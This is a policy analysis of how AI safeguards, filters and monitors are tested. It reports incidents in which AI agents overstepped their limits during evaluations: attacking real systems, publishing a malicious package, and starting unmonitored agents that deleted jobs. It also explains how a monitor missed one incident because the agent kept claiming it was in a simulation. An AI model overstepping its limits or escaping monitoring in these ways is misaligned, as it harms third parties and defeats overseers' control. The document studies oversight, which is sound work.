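Testers can send a filter thousands of realistic harmful requests, but few real cases are known in which an agent does serious harm on its own initiative. To test a monitor, they therefore stage such cases, for example by instructing a model to attempt something harmful in an artificial setting, and count how often the monitor detects them.

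A monitor's recall depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of obvious misbehaviour and 60% of subtle misbehaviour. If 95% of the staged cases are obvious, measured recall is 97%. If only half the real cases are obvious, recall in deployment is about 80%. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026) found that one retired OpenAI monitor missed under 1% of staged harmful actions in basic tests and up to 23% in harder ones.

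Staged cases may also differ from real ones in what the model believes. Anthropic built a simulation based on an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the real internet. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 simulated runs, and in each of those runs it correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. A monitor's results on these runs may not apply to an agent that knows the harm is real.

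### Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents

Anthropic has published more than most developers about how it monitors the agents its staff use. Its February 2026 Risk Report covered several layers, including automatic offline review of Claude Code use, checks on proposed code changes, and security monitoring. The August 2026 Risk Report describes the offline system in more detail. Claude Opus 4.8 first follows written instructions to look for trouble in transcripts, and a second stage then filters what it flags. Anthropic designed the system mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also to catch unusually reckless actions.

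The August report also says that the most autonomous internal agents work in closed environments or under auto-mode classifiers, and that an automated reviewer checks changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

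In April, three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic corrected it to say that its attack tests had covered only one key component of a monitoring system.

In the most informative test, Anthropic ran several of its safeguards on transcripts from three incidents in which models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

| Model in the incident | Actions flagged by each cyber classifier | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
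|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Over 40% | 66% | Probably missed (about 1% of actions flagged) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Over 40% | 55% | Caught (about 50% of actions during the attack flagged) |
| Internal research model | Over 40% | 7% | Caught, but probably only because the model remarked on the harm |

The cyber classifiers, the filters on Anthropic's released models, look best, but they flag offensive security work in general. They also flagged many actions the models took before reaching the internet, while doing what Anthropic had asked. Anthropic leaves the classifiers off in cyber evaluations for this reason. The comparison doesn't include how often each safeguard flags harmless runs, so readers can't tell which is best overall.

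The offline monitor probably missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated its actions as permitted. When Anthropic showed the monitor the transcript without the reasoning, it flagged about 50% of the actions. Removing the reasoning would not always help, because the monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the internal research model's actions.

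Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July they described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, partly because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. They later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way, and that they should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

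Many monitors are built from the same models they watch, so a monitor might share the agent's faults. The Mythos 5 case offers some reassurance. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw single results from the incident, without the earlier context, were much more likely than the original to take them as signs of a real system. Perhaps a reviewer that hasn't spent hours on the task has less reason to explain the evidence away.

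Anthropic says its new blocking monitors "reliably" catch the behaviour in these incidents. But it built the monitors in response to these incidents, so the result is weak evidence about how well they will work in future ones. Testing a repaired filter against a known jailbreak has the same limitation.

### The search for unauthorised access

Anthropic's search of its own records tests detection on unstaged incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search was prompted by OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have had internet access. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and had found three incidents by 24 July.

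The search was quick, but it came about three months after the earliest of the three incidents, which dated from April. The malicious package in the Mythos 5 incident was online for about an hour before the software registry's own security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it in that time. An offline monitor that reported every problem within a day would still have been too late to prevent this harm. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

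The search was also incomplete. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic to ask what the 141,006 runs covered and whether the three incidents were the only ones. There was a fourth, from January, which went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. This set contained the fourth incident, so even a perfect reviewer would have missed it because of the gap in coverage. Staff noticed the omission in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

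Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 1.9%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A search with a 47% chance of finding each incident would find all four about 5% of the time, if the chances were independent. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, so recall for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour could be lower. And because the first scan looked for internet access, the search provides little evidence about harm inside a closed system, such as an agent quietly damaging the code it was supposed to improve.

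### Grades for accidents and for concealment

Accidental misbehaviour here means that an agent oversteps its limits through error or recklessness without trying to hide it. One claim is that searching past transcripts finds most of the serious cases where such misbehaviour gives an agent unauthorised access over the internet. The evidence for this claim is graded low. It loses one level because only Anthropic ran the search and another because four incidents are too few to estimate recall. The lack of an adaptive test matters little because a careless agent doesn't adapt to a monitor, and the affected organisations' failure to notice the incidents provides a rough baseline. Selective reporting doesn't lower the grade further because Anthropic published several results that reflect badly on its monitors, but readers still have to trust its selection. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger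 thezvi was moderately reassured by the August report, presuming that the company had not silently left out the worst.

The evidence that monitors catch accidental misbehaviour early enough to prevent harm is graded very low. It consists mainly of Anthropic's replays of three incidents, where results varied widely between monitors and had no matching false-alarm rates. The evidence that a monitoring system can miss serious accidental misbehaviour is graded high, because the January incident went undetected for months.

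The evidence that monitors catch most harmful actions by an agent trying to hide them is graded very low. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four incidents, so its searches provide no known case on which to measure recall. The searches would also have returned the same result if some agents had hidden their actions well. The remaining evidence comes from staged tests, and nobody has shown which of them resemble a real attempt. The evidence may also go out of date quickly. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

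## From a tested safeguard to lower risk in deployment

Most of the evidence about refusal training, filters and monitors concerns their efficacy in tests, but the public cares more about their effectiveness in deployment. A safeguard with excellent test results may prevent very little harm if it isn't running on the systems attackers use, if the safeguards around it fail at the same time, or if attackers put up with the delay it causes.

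### When a safeguard isn't running

Suppose a filter stops 98% of harmful attempts and runs on 99% of them. The share that gets past is then

(0.99 × 2%) + (0.01 × 100%) ≈ 3%

A third of the attempts that get through come from the 1% that the filter never checked. If a tenth of attackers find and use this gap, the share of attempts that get through rises to about 12%, and improving the filter further hardly changes it.

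Anthropic had a gap of this kind for eleven months. It employs contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate their answers. In May 2025 the company first released models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Constantin, citing the company's August Risk Report, writes that from then until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors vetted these people, and Anthropic admits that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about.

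The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have alerted reviewers.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent in the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

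This is fairly reassuring, but the review was least thorough for the red-teaming transcripts, where it mattered most. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in that role could routinely ask for dangerous information without looking suspicious. Yet staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If none of those 30 was concerning, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been, at 95% confidence. The result also depends on how much harmful content Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

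Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It was more troubled that the gap implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its February 2026 Risk Report had not considered the human feedback platforms, and Anthropic has since raised that report's risk rating. thezvi agrees that this is the right concern. If someone told him they had got past Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them rather than found a jailbreak.

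In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, this included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks.

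Safeguards also differ between users by design. Fable and Mythos have different filters, outside testers get unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic's staff run agents under separate rules. Each arrangement has good reasons behind it, but developers need to report on each separately, as GovAI recommends.

Users can also get the wrong safeguards by accident. Anthropic is building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations than it intends. In one case that thezvi describes, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task. That agent started other unmonitored agents on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found out because the agent deleted other jobs there, apparently by mistake.

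Testing coverage should take much less work than testing resistance to attack. A developer could list every route by which anyone can reach a model, regularly test each route with requests the filter should block, and check that the filter blocks and records them. This would probably have exposed the contractor gap within days. OpenAI's statement that its biology filter runs on all of ChatGPT agent's traffic may well be true, but without a published check it is only an assurance, so the evidence for it is graded very low.

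### Layers that fail together

Developers don't expect any single safeguard to be perfect. When Anthropic introduced its biology classifiers in May 2025, it published a plan that also included offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response to jailbreaks. Combining safeguards in this way gives less protection if they fail on the same attempts.

Suppose there are three layers and each misses 10% of harmful attempts. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

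0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

If the attempts that defeat one layer defeat them all, the share is 10%, and the second and third layers add nothing.

Even a small overlap in the attempts that each layer misses makes the 0.1% figure far too low. Suppose 1% of attempts defeat every layer, perhaps because they are in a language that none of the layers handles well, and the layers fail independently on the rest. Each layer still misses 10% of attempts overall, but about 1.1% now get past all three, roughly ten times the original figure.

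Differences between attackers can also make layers fail together more often than their average miss rates suggest, even if the layers have no weakness in common. Suppose nine in ten attackers are novices and the tenth is an expert. Each layer misses 2% of novices' attempts and 82% of experts' attempts, so the average miss rate is again 10%. But about 5.5% of all attempts get past all three layers, and nearly all of those are by experts. Multiplying average miss rates therefore greatly underestimates the risk from the attackers who matter most.

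To check whether layers fail independently, testers need to record whether each layer catches each attack, including attacks that an earlier layer has already stopped. If the second layer misses 10% of all attacks but 60% of the attacks that the first layer missed, the two layers share a weakness. Anthropic's replay of bug-bounty attacks on its 2025 filters provided part of this data. Adding an output filter cut the success rate from 2% to 0.5%, so about a quarter of the attacks that had beaten the earlier layers also beat the output filter. To know whether a quarter is high, one would need the output filter's miss rate on the full set of attacks.

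By the rule of three, showing that a stack lets through only 0.1% of attacks would also take about 3,000 attempts without a success. Those attempts would have to target the whole stack, because people who attack one layer at a time may never look for a method that defeats every layer.

Layers can also fail together without an attack. One setting removed both blocking and logging from the contractors' traffic, so it disabled two apparently separate layers. Red-teaming the public product would not have revealed this. Someone has to check each setting, credential and supplier to see which layers it could disable.

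### From attackers' effort to an estimate of risk

Even a complete and well-tested stack only makes misuse harder. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might build on this to argue that its AI assistant doesn't raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a threshold. AISI's short introduction to the paper, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, says the purpose is to make safeguard tests useful for decisions about releasing a model.

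The attackers in the example are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. A red team tries to get those requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. The result is a curve for each tester, relating time spent to requests fulfilled.
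3. The developer adjusts the curves for safeguards that are awkward to test at the same time. For example, it doesn't ban testers' accounts, which would interrupt the search. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.
4. The developer combines the curves into an estimate of *E*(*r*), the extra time a novice would need to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

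This estimate then goes into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Let *u*(*t*) be the chance that a novice succeeds after working for time *t* with an unprotected assistant, *s*(*t*) the same chance with a safeguarded one, and *n*(*t*) the chance with no AI at all. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day,

*s*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *u*(*r*/*Q*)

In words, a novice with the safeguarded assistant gets just as far, but later. The added harm per year is

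*aD* ∫ [*s*(*t*) − *n*(*t*)] *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a success, and *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. (The paper's own formula for the case without AI contains *u* where its definitions call for *n*, apparently a misprint.) Safeguards reduce harm in this model only because some people give up before they finish.

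As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose there are 10 attempts a year, and a novice who keeps going long enough has a 10% chance of success. The work takes 60 days with an unprotected assistant, and the safeguards add another 90 days.

| Situation | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Expected successes per year | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | 5% | 0.05 | none |
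| Unprotected assistant | 60 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Safeguarded assistant | 150 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Safeguarded assistant after someone shares a universal jailbreak | 65 | 38% | 0.38 | 0.33 |

If the developer's threshold is an increase of 0.1 successes a year, it can release the safeguarded assistant but not the unprotected one. The last row shows why it has to keep testing after release. In the safety case, the red team continues to look for weaknesses, using whatever jailbreaks appear online or on black markets. If the model predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

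A one-month deadline may be fast enough because a novice needs time to make use of a jailbreak. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards, risk took about three months to cross the threshold. They describe the one-month deadline as arbitrary, and the three-month result depends on their example numbers.

### Where the safety case is weakest

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and say that some are false. They respond that a developer can make each one conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is harder for some assumptions than for others.

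The number of attempts is probably the hardest to estimate. The added harm is proportional to *a*, so if there were 30 attempts a year instead of 10, the increase with the safeguarded assistant would be 0.15 and the developer should not release it, even though the safeguards and the red team's results would be the same. In the model, *a* also doesn't depend on what the assistant can do, but a capable assistant might encourage people who would otherwise never have tried, and news of a universal jailbreak might encourage more.

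Another assumption is that novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected assistant. Real attackers can take a blocked question to another company's model or a textbook. Clymer and colleagues let the red team choose the easiest requests first, which favours the attackers. But if an attacker can get the hardest answers elsewhere, the safeguard will delay them less in deployment than it did in the test.

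The argument also holds only if harm develops slowly, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. That condition fits a biological weapon better than a cyberattack. In one breach described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a response that took a month would have come too late to stop them.

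The contractor gap bears on the claim that the safeguards will stay in place, a part of the argument that gets very little attention. The paper supports this claim with the developer's own procedures and the observation that nobody outside the company seems likely to be able to remove the safeguards. The paper appeared in May 2025, the month Anthropic's gap began. No outsider removed Anthropic's classifiers, but the company's procedures didn't prevent the mistake or reveal it for eleven months.

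Finally, much of the evidence in the safety case is expert assessment, which is the only support listed for the claims that the requests are representative, that the model's numbers are conservative, and that the simulation covers the worst case. An estimate of harm can't be more certain than the inputs it depends on, so even with excellent red-teaming, the grade for the final risk figure would be very low. Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, but they still think an uncertain model is generally better than none, which seems right. A critic who thinks there are 30 attempts a year can enter that number and see whether the decision changes.

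### What misuse reports can show

If models and assumptions are this uncertain, it makes sense to look at actual incidents. Anthropic's misuse report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia used Claude throughout its operations and targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe. In another, a criminal used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack further victims. Account bans and identity checks are less useful in cases like this because the account belongs to someone else.

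The claim that safeguards can fail in deployment gets a high grade because these cases are strong evidence for it. The cases can't show how often safeguards fail, since Anthropic says it chose them for being notable and novel, not typical.

Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of the reported misuse involved Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic points out that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks, which may be why. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only a little over two months of the period, and thezvi refers to its relatively low adoption. Criminals may also have been content with the older models, or Anthropic may have missed some cases.

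The expected number of known successful attacks is roughly

attempts × share that succeed × share of successes that someone detects

Very different situations can give the same result. Each row of this table, again with invented numbers, produces half a known case a year.

| Explanation | Attempts per year | Share that succeed | Share of successes detected | Actual successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
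| Few attempts | 1 | 50% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Good protection | 50 | 1% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Poor detection | 50 | 20% | 5% | 10 |

A year without a known case would be unsurprising in all three situations, although in the last there is twenty times as much harm.

Poor detection is a realistic possibility. The contractor gap is one example, and another is that Anthropic took about seven months to notice that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during an evaluation. In a letter about three similar incidents, Rep. Casar's office (2026) stressed that they happened without the company's knowledge and complained that it had not released the relevant logs. Without those logs, outsiders have little chance of finding what the company missed.

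Companies may also detect misuse and not publish it. According to *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2026 that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of its platform to develop biological weapons. Until then, companies could have found any number of cases without the public knowing. The cases Anthropic then published are also hard to interpret. The Associated Press story *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one in which the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for risky research on the chikungunya virus. The research may have been dangerous, but applying for scientific funding is not a clear sign of terrorist intent, so it is hard to say whether the block prevented an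 attack, an accident or no harm at all.

Counts of enforcement actions have a similar problem. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. A higher number next time could mean more misuse, better detection or stricter rules. The company's child safety figures show how much such totals depend on the detector. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known abuse material and 2,018 from a classifier that recognises new material. Without the classifier, the company would have made about 2,000 fewer reports for the same amount of abuse.

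Bug bounties can run for as long as a model is on sale, so they also provide a kind of field evidence. But a month with few reports may mean only that participants lost interest or sold their findings to someone else. From the August Risk Report, thezvi gathers that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels, so a lack of reports from those channels is weak evidence that the safeguards are holding. The developer in the example safety case has a better indicator, the black-market price of jailbreaks, which it monitors so that it can buy any that come within a novice's budget. A rising price would be some evidence that the safeguards were getting harder to break.

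Developers could measure detection directly by having testers pose as attackers on the live service, without warning the people who review alerts, and counting how many are caught. They could also compare the cases found by internal monitoring with those reported by outsiders. If monitoring finds 40 cases, outsiders report 20, and 10 are on both lists, then monitoring caught half of the cases outsiders reported. If the two sources are independent, this suggests about 80 cases in total, half of which monitoring missed. Independence is again doubtful because both sources probably notice the clumsiest attackers, which would make the true total higher.

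For now, the evidence that safeguards have reduced actual harm from AI misuse is graded very low. It comes almost entirely from cases that developers themselves selected, with no baseline for how much harm would have occurred otherwise. The safeguards may still have prevented a great deal of harm.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial could provide the missing baseline, at least for novices. All participants would attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, with one group working without AI, one using a model without safeguards and one using the same model with them. The difference in performance between the last two groups would measure the safeguards' effect.

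Two studies of novices come close to this design, but neither isolates a safeguard. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial of help from AI models with 153 novices in a real laboratory, and found no significant effect on completing a core set of tasks. OpenAI's quiz study of ChatGPT agent had no group using the agent with its safeguards off.

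One obstacle is the number of participants a trial would need. If an unprotected model raised the share of novices who finish a task from 10% to 20%, and the safeguards brought it back to 10%, a trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With three groups (no model, unprotected model and safeguarded model), that is about 600 people, many of whom would need laboratory space and supervision.

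The choice of model also matters, because safeguards can only remove help that a model would otherwise give. If Hong and colleagues had added a group using the same models with safeguards, they would probably have found no difference there either, however good the safeguards were. A useful trial would need a model that clearly helps novices when used without safeguards, and a developer willing to let several hundred people use it that way.

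## Independent tests and replication

Outsiders don't need to ask the developer before testing a product that is already on sale, but they need the developer's help to check most other claims about safeguards. What they can conclude depends on how much help they get.

### Four kinds of outside check

The easiest independent check is to read a developer's argument and judge whether the evidence supports it. METR published at least five such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. A careful reviewer can find a bad inference or a missing result this way, but won't discover a new jailbreak.

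Independent testers can test a live product with only an account and a budget, as FAR.AI did for its AI Security Leaderboard. Such tests can reveal failures in the system that customers use, but the testers usually can't tell which layer of safeguards blocked an attack or what the model would have done with its safeguards off.

Some independent testers get access that customers don't. AISI, for example, could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that reviews GPT-5.6's conversations. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic and found weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its AI agents. METR thinks these weaknesses would be very hard for current models to exploit.

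Replication means repeating the developer's experiment with the same attacks, system and scoring. It shows whether the developer's reported result was right, but it can't correct a poor choice of test, such as an old list of jailbreaks.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers who grant further access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. Published replications of developers' tests of deployed safeguards are hard to find.

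### Why replications are rare

In unlearning research, outside groups could repeat earlier tests because they had the models and methods. With commercial products, the version the developer tested is often no longer available by the time anyone else could test it. In an extreme case, the launch version of Claude Fable 5 was on sale for only a few days before the export controls, so anyone repeating the bug bounty on that version had only those days to do it.

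*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) recommends stable access, meaning that evaluators can keep using the same model after the developer has replaced it. Evaluators would also need stable access to filters, because if a developer patches a jailbreak and a second team then fails to reproduce it, that failure doesn't show whether the first team was wrong or the patch worked.

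Developers have good reason to keep attack data private, because a full record of a bug bounty would give attackers a list of methods to try, including some that might work on other companies' models. A complete replication also requires a version of the model without the safeguard, which few developers would share.

Nobody could exactly repeat human experts' search for attacks, because new experts would have different ideas and the original ones would remember what they had learned. Outsiders could, however, replay the recorded attacks and score the answers. To make this possible, a developer could keep a frozen copy of each filter with its test records and give an outside team access to both under a confidentiality agreement.

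Suppose a developer reports that 2% of attacks succeeded, and outsiders rescore a random sample of 300 answers the developer counted as failures. If they find no successes, the rule of three puts the share of missed successes at no more than about 1%, so the true rate is unlikely to exceed 3%. This check would take a few people perhaps a week and would address one of the most common doubts about developers' figures.

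### What evaluators get to see

Charnock and colleagues describe access in terms of what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine the first two into three levels and match each to a standard in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that involves.

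| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internals, such as activations | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
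| AL3 | White-box: see all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | "More innovative" processes |

The time evaluators get with a model before release also varies, from none to more than 20 working days. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model and rerun any that went wrong.

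Giving evaluators more access also carries risks. They could leak a filter's weaknesses, and those who work for several AI companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems with methods already used in other industries, such as on-site document rooms, accounts that expire, and interfaces that let evaluators examine a model's internals without getting a copy of the model.

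The taxonomy is for tests of dangerous capabilities, where safeguards mostly get in the way because they hide what the model can do. People who test safeguards need them exactly as customers encounter them, plus a version of the model without them as a baseline. Black-box access is enough for that comparison if the developer supplies a model without refusals or turns off its classifiers. A developer could support a much better safeguard test than most outsiders can run today without revealing anything about the model's internals. FAR.AI had no version without safeguards to use as a baseline for its leaderboard.

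### The AI Assurance Levels

Charnock and colleagues' levels describe what evaluators receive. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. They define an audit as outsiders using non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards.

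At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the whole company. Auditors take even less for granted at AAL-3 and less again at AAL-4, where they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

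Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "the peak of current practices", which implies that most outside checks in January 2026 fell short of it. Standards for working with outside assessors were only beginning to appear, and developers had substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used non-public information. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for leading AI developers in general, and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now, for technical and organisational reasons.

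The emphasis on the whole company is justified, because testing only the public product could not have revealed Anthropic's contractor gap. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically once an important assumption stops being true, which would suit filters that change every few weeks.

Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if audits became standard. The recommendations therefore deserve close scrutiny, but the description of current practice matches the cases where evaluators have published their terms.

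A high assurance level would not by itself mean that the evidence for a safeguard is good. For example, an AAL-2 audit could give strong grounds for concluding that a company had hardly tested its filter.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). In that section of the August report, Anthropic argues, among other things, that its mitigations would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. The reviewers call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. After Anthropic's feedback, METR made minor changes to wording, clarity and methodology but did not change its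 conclusions.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), reports that METR's review questions the methodology of Anthropic's report but affirms that the risk is low. METR therefore supports the overall conclusion more than the way Anthropic reached it. Since the reviewers had only the report to go on, their agreement shows that informed outsiders found the conclusion believable, but it doesn't provide a new measurement of how well any mitigation works.

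In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) accepted one of Anthropic's conclusions but rejected the argument for it. The conclusion was that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. This was a claim about a model's abilities, not a mitigation, but the same problems could arise with either. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it.

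METR agreed with the conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

METR also published two versions of that review, one of the report as METR first received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix on the differences. This is good practice because otherwise a developer can fix the worst faults during the review and leave readers thinking the original was sound.

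### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic announced better terms five days before the October review came out, but METR had already agreed to do the review and didn't benefit from them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says a METR team now has "employee-like access" and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish all its safety information, since some would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive, so it wants outsiders to study that information and report their conclusions.

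The team's six members can publish without a veto from Anthropic, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that they have company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material,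 and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The deeper access also led to a sharper disagreement. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's opinion is now better informed than it was in the spring, but outsiders have less of the evidence they would need to check it, so they have to trust METR's judgement more.

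Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's evaluators should not count as independent. The essay appeared in September, after Anthropic's chief executive promised embedded evaluators and compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them, and that they are too close to the people they assess. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

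Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's authority, since a bank can't dismiss its regulator. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is harder to reconcile with METR's record, because it called the company's evidence inadequate in May and disputed the threshold in November. But public disagreements can't show what other criticism METR may have withheld. It would be more reassuring if several unconnected groups had the same access.

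Accenture, a consulting firm, will attack Anthropic's newest models and test its safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code of any Anthropic customer. These ties are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither source exists yet. There are also no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

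### Government testers

As a government institute, AISI doesn't need a developer's money, and it has repeatedly found failures that other testers missed, as it did with GPT-5.6 and Fable 5.

AISI's testing is weakened by its dependence on voluntary access. Charnock and colleagues note that companies often undergo outside assessments that no law requires, and a company that grants access voluntarily can withhold it for the next model. AISI could still test that model after release, but it would lack the inside information that made its tests so demanding, and it would find problems only once the public had the model. Depending on voluntary access also gives an institute a reason to avoid annoying the companies it tests, even if it never acts on that reason. A legal right of access would remove that pressure, at least in the country that granted it.

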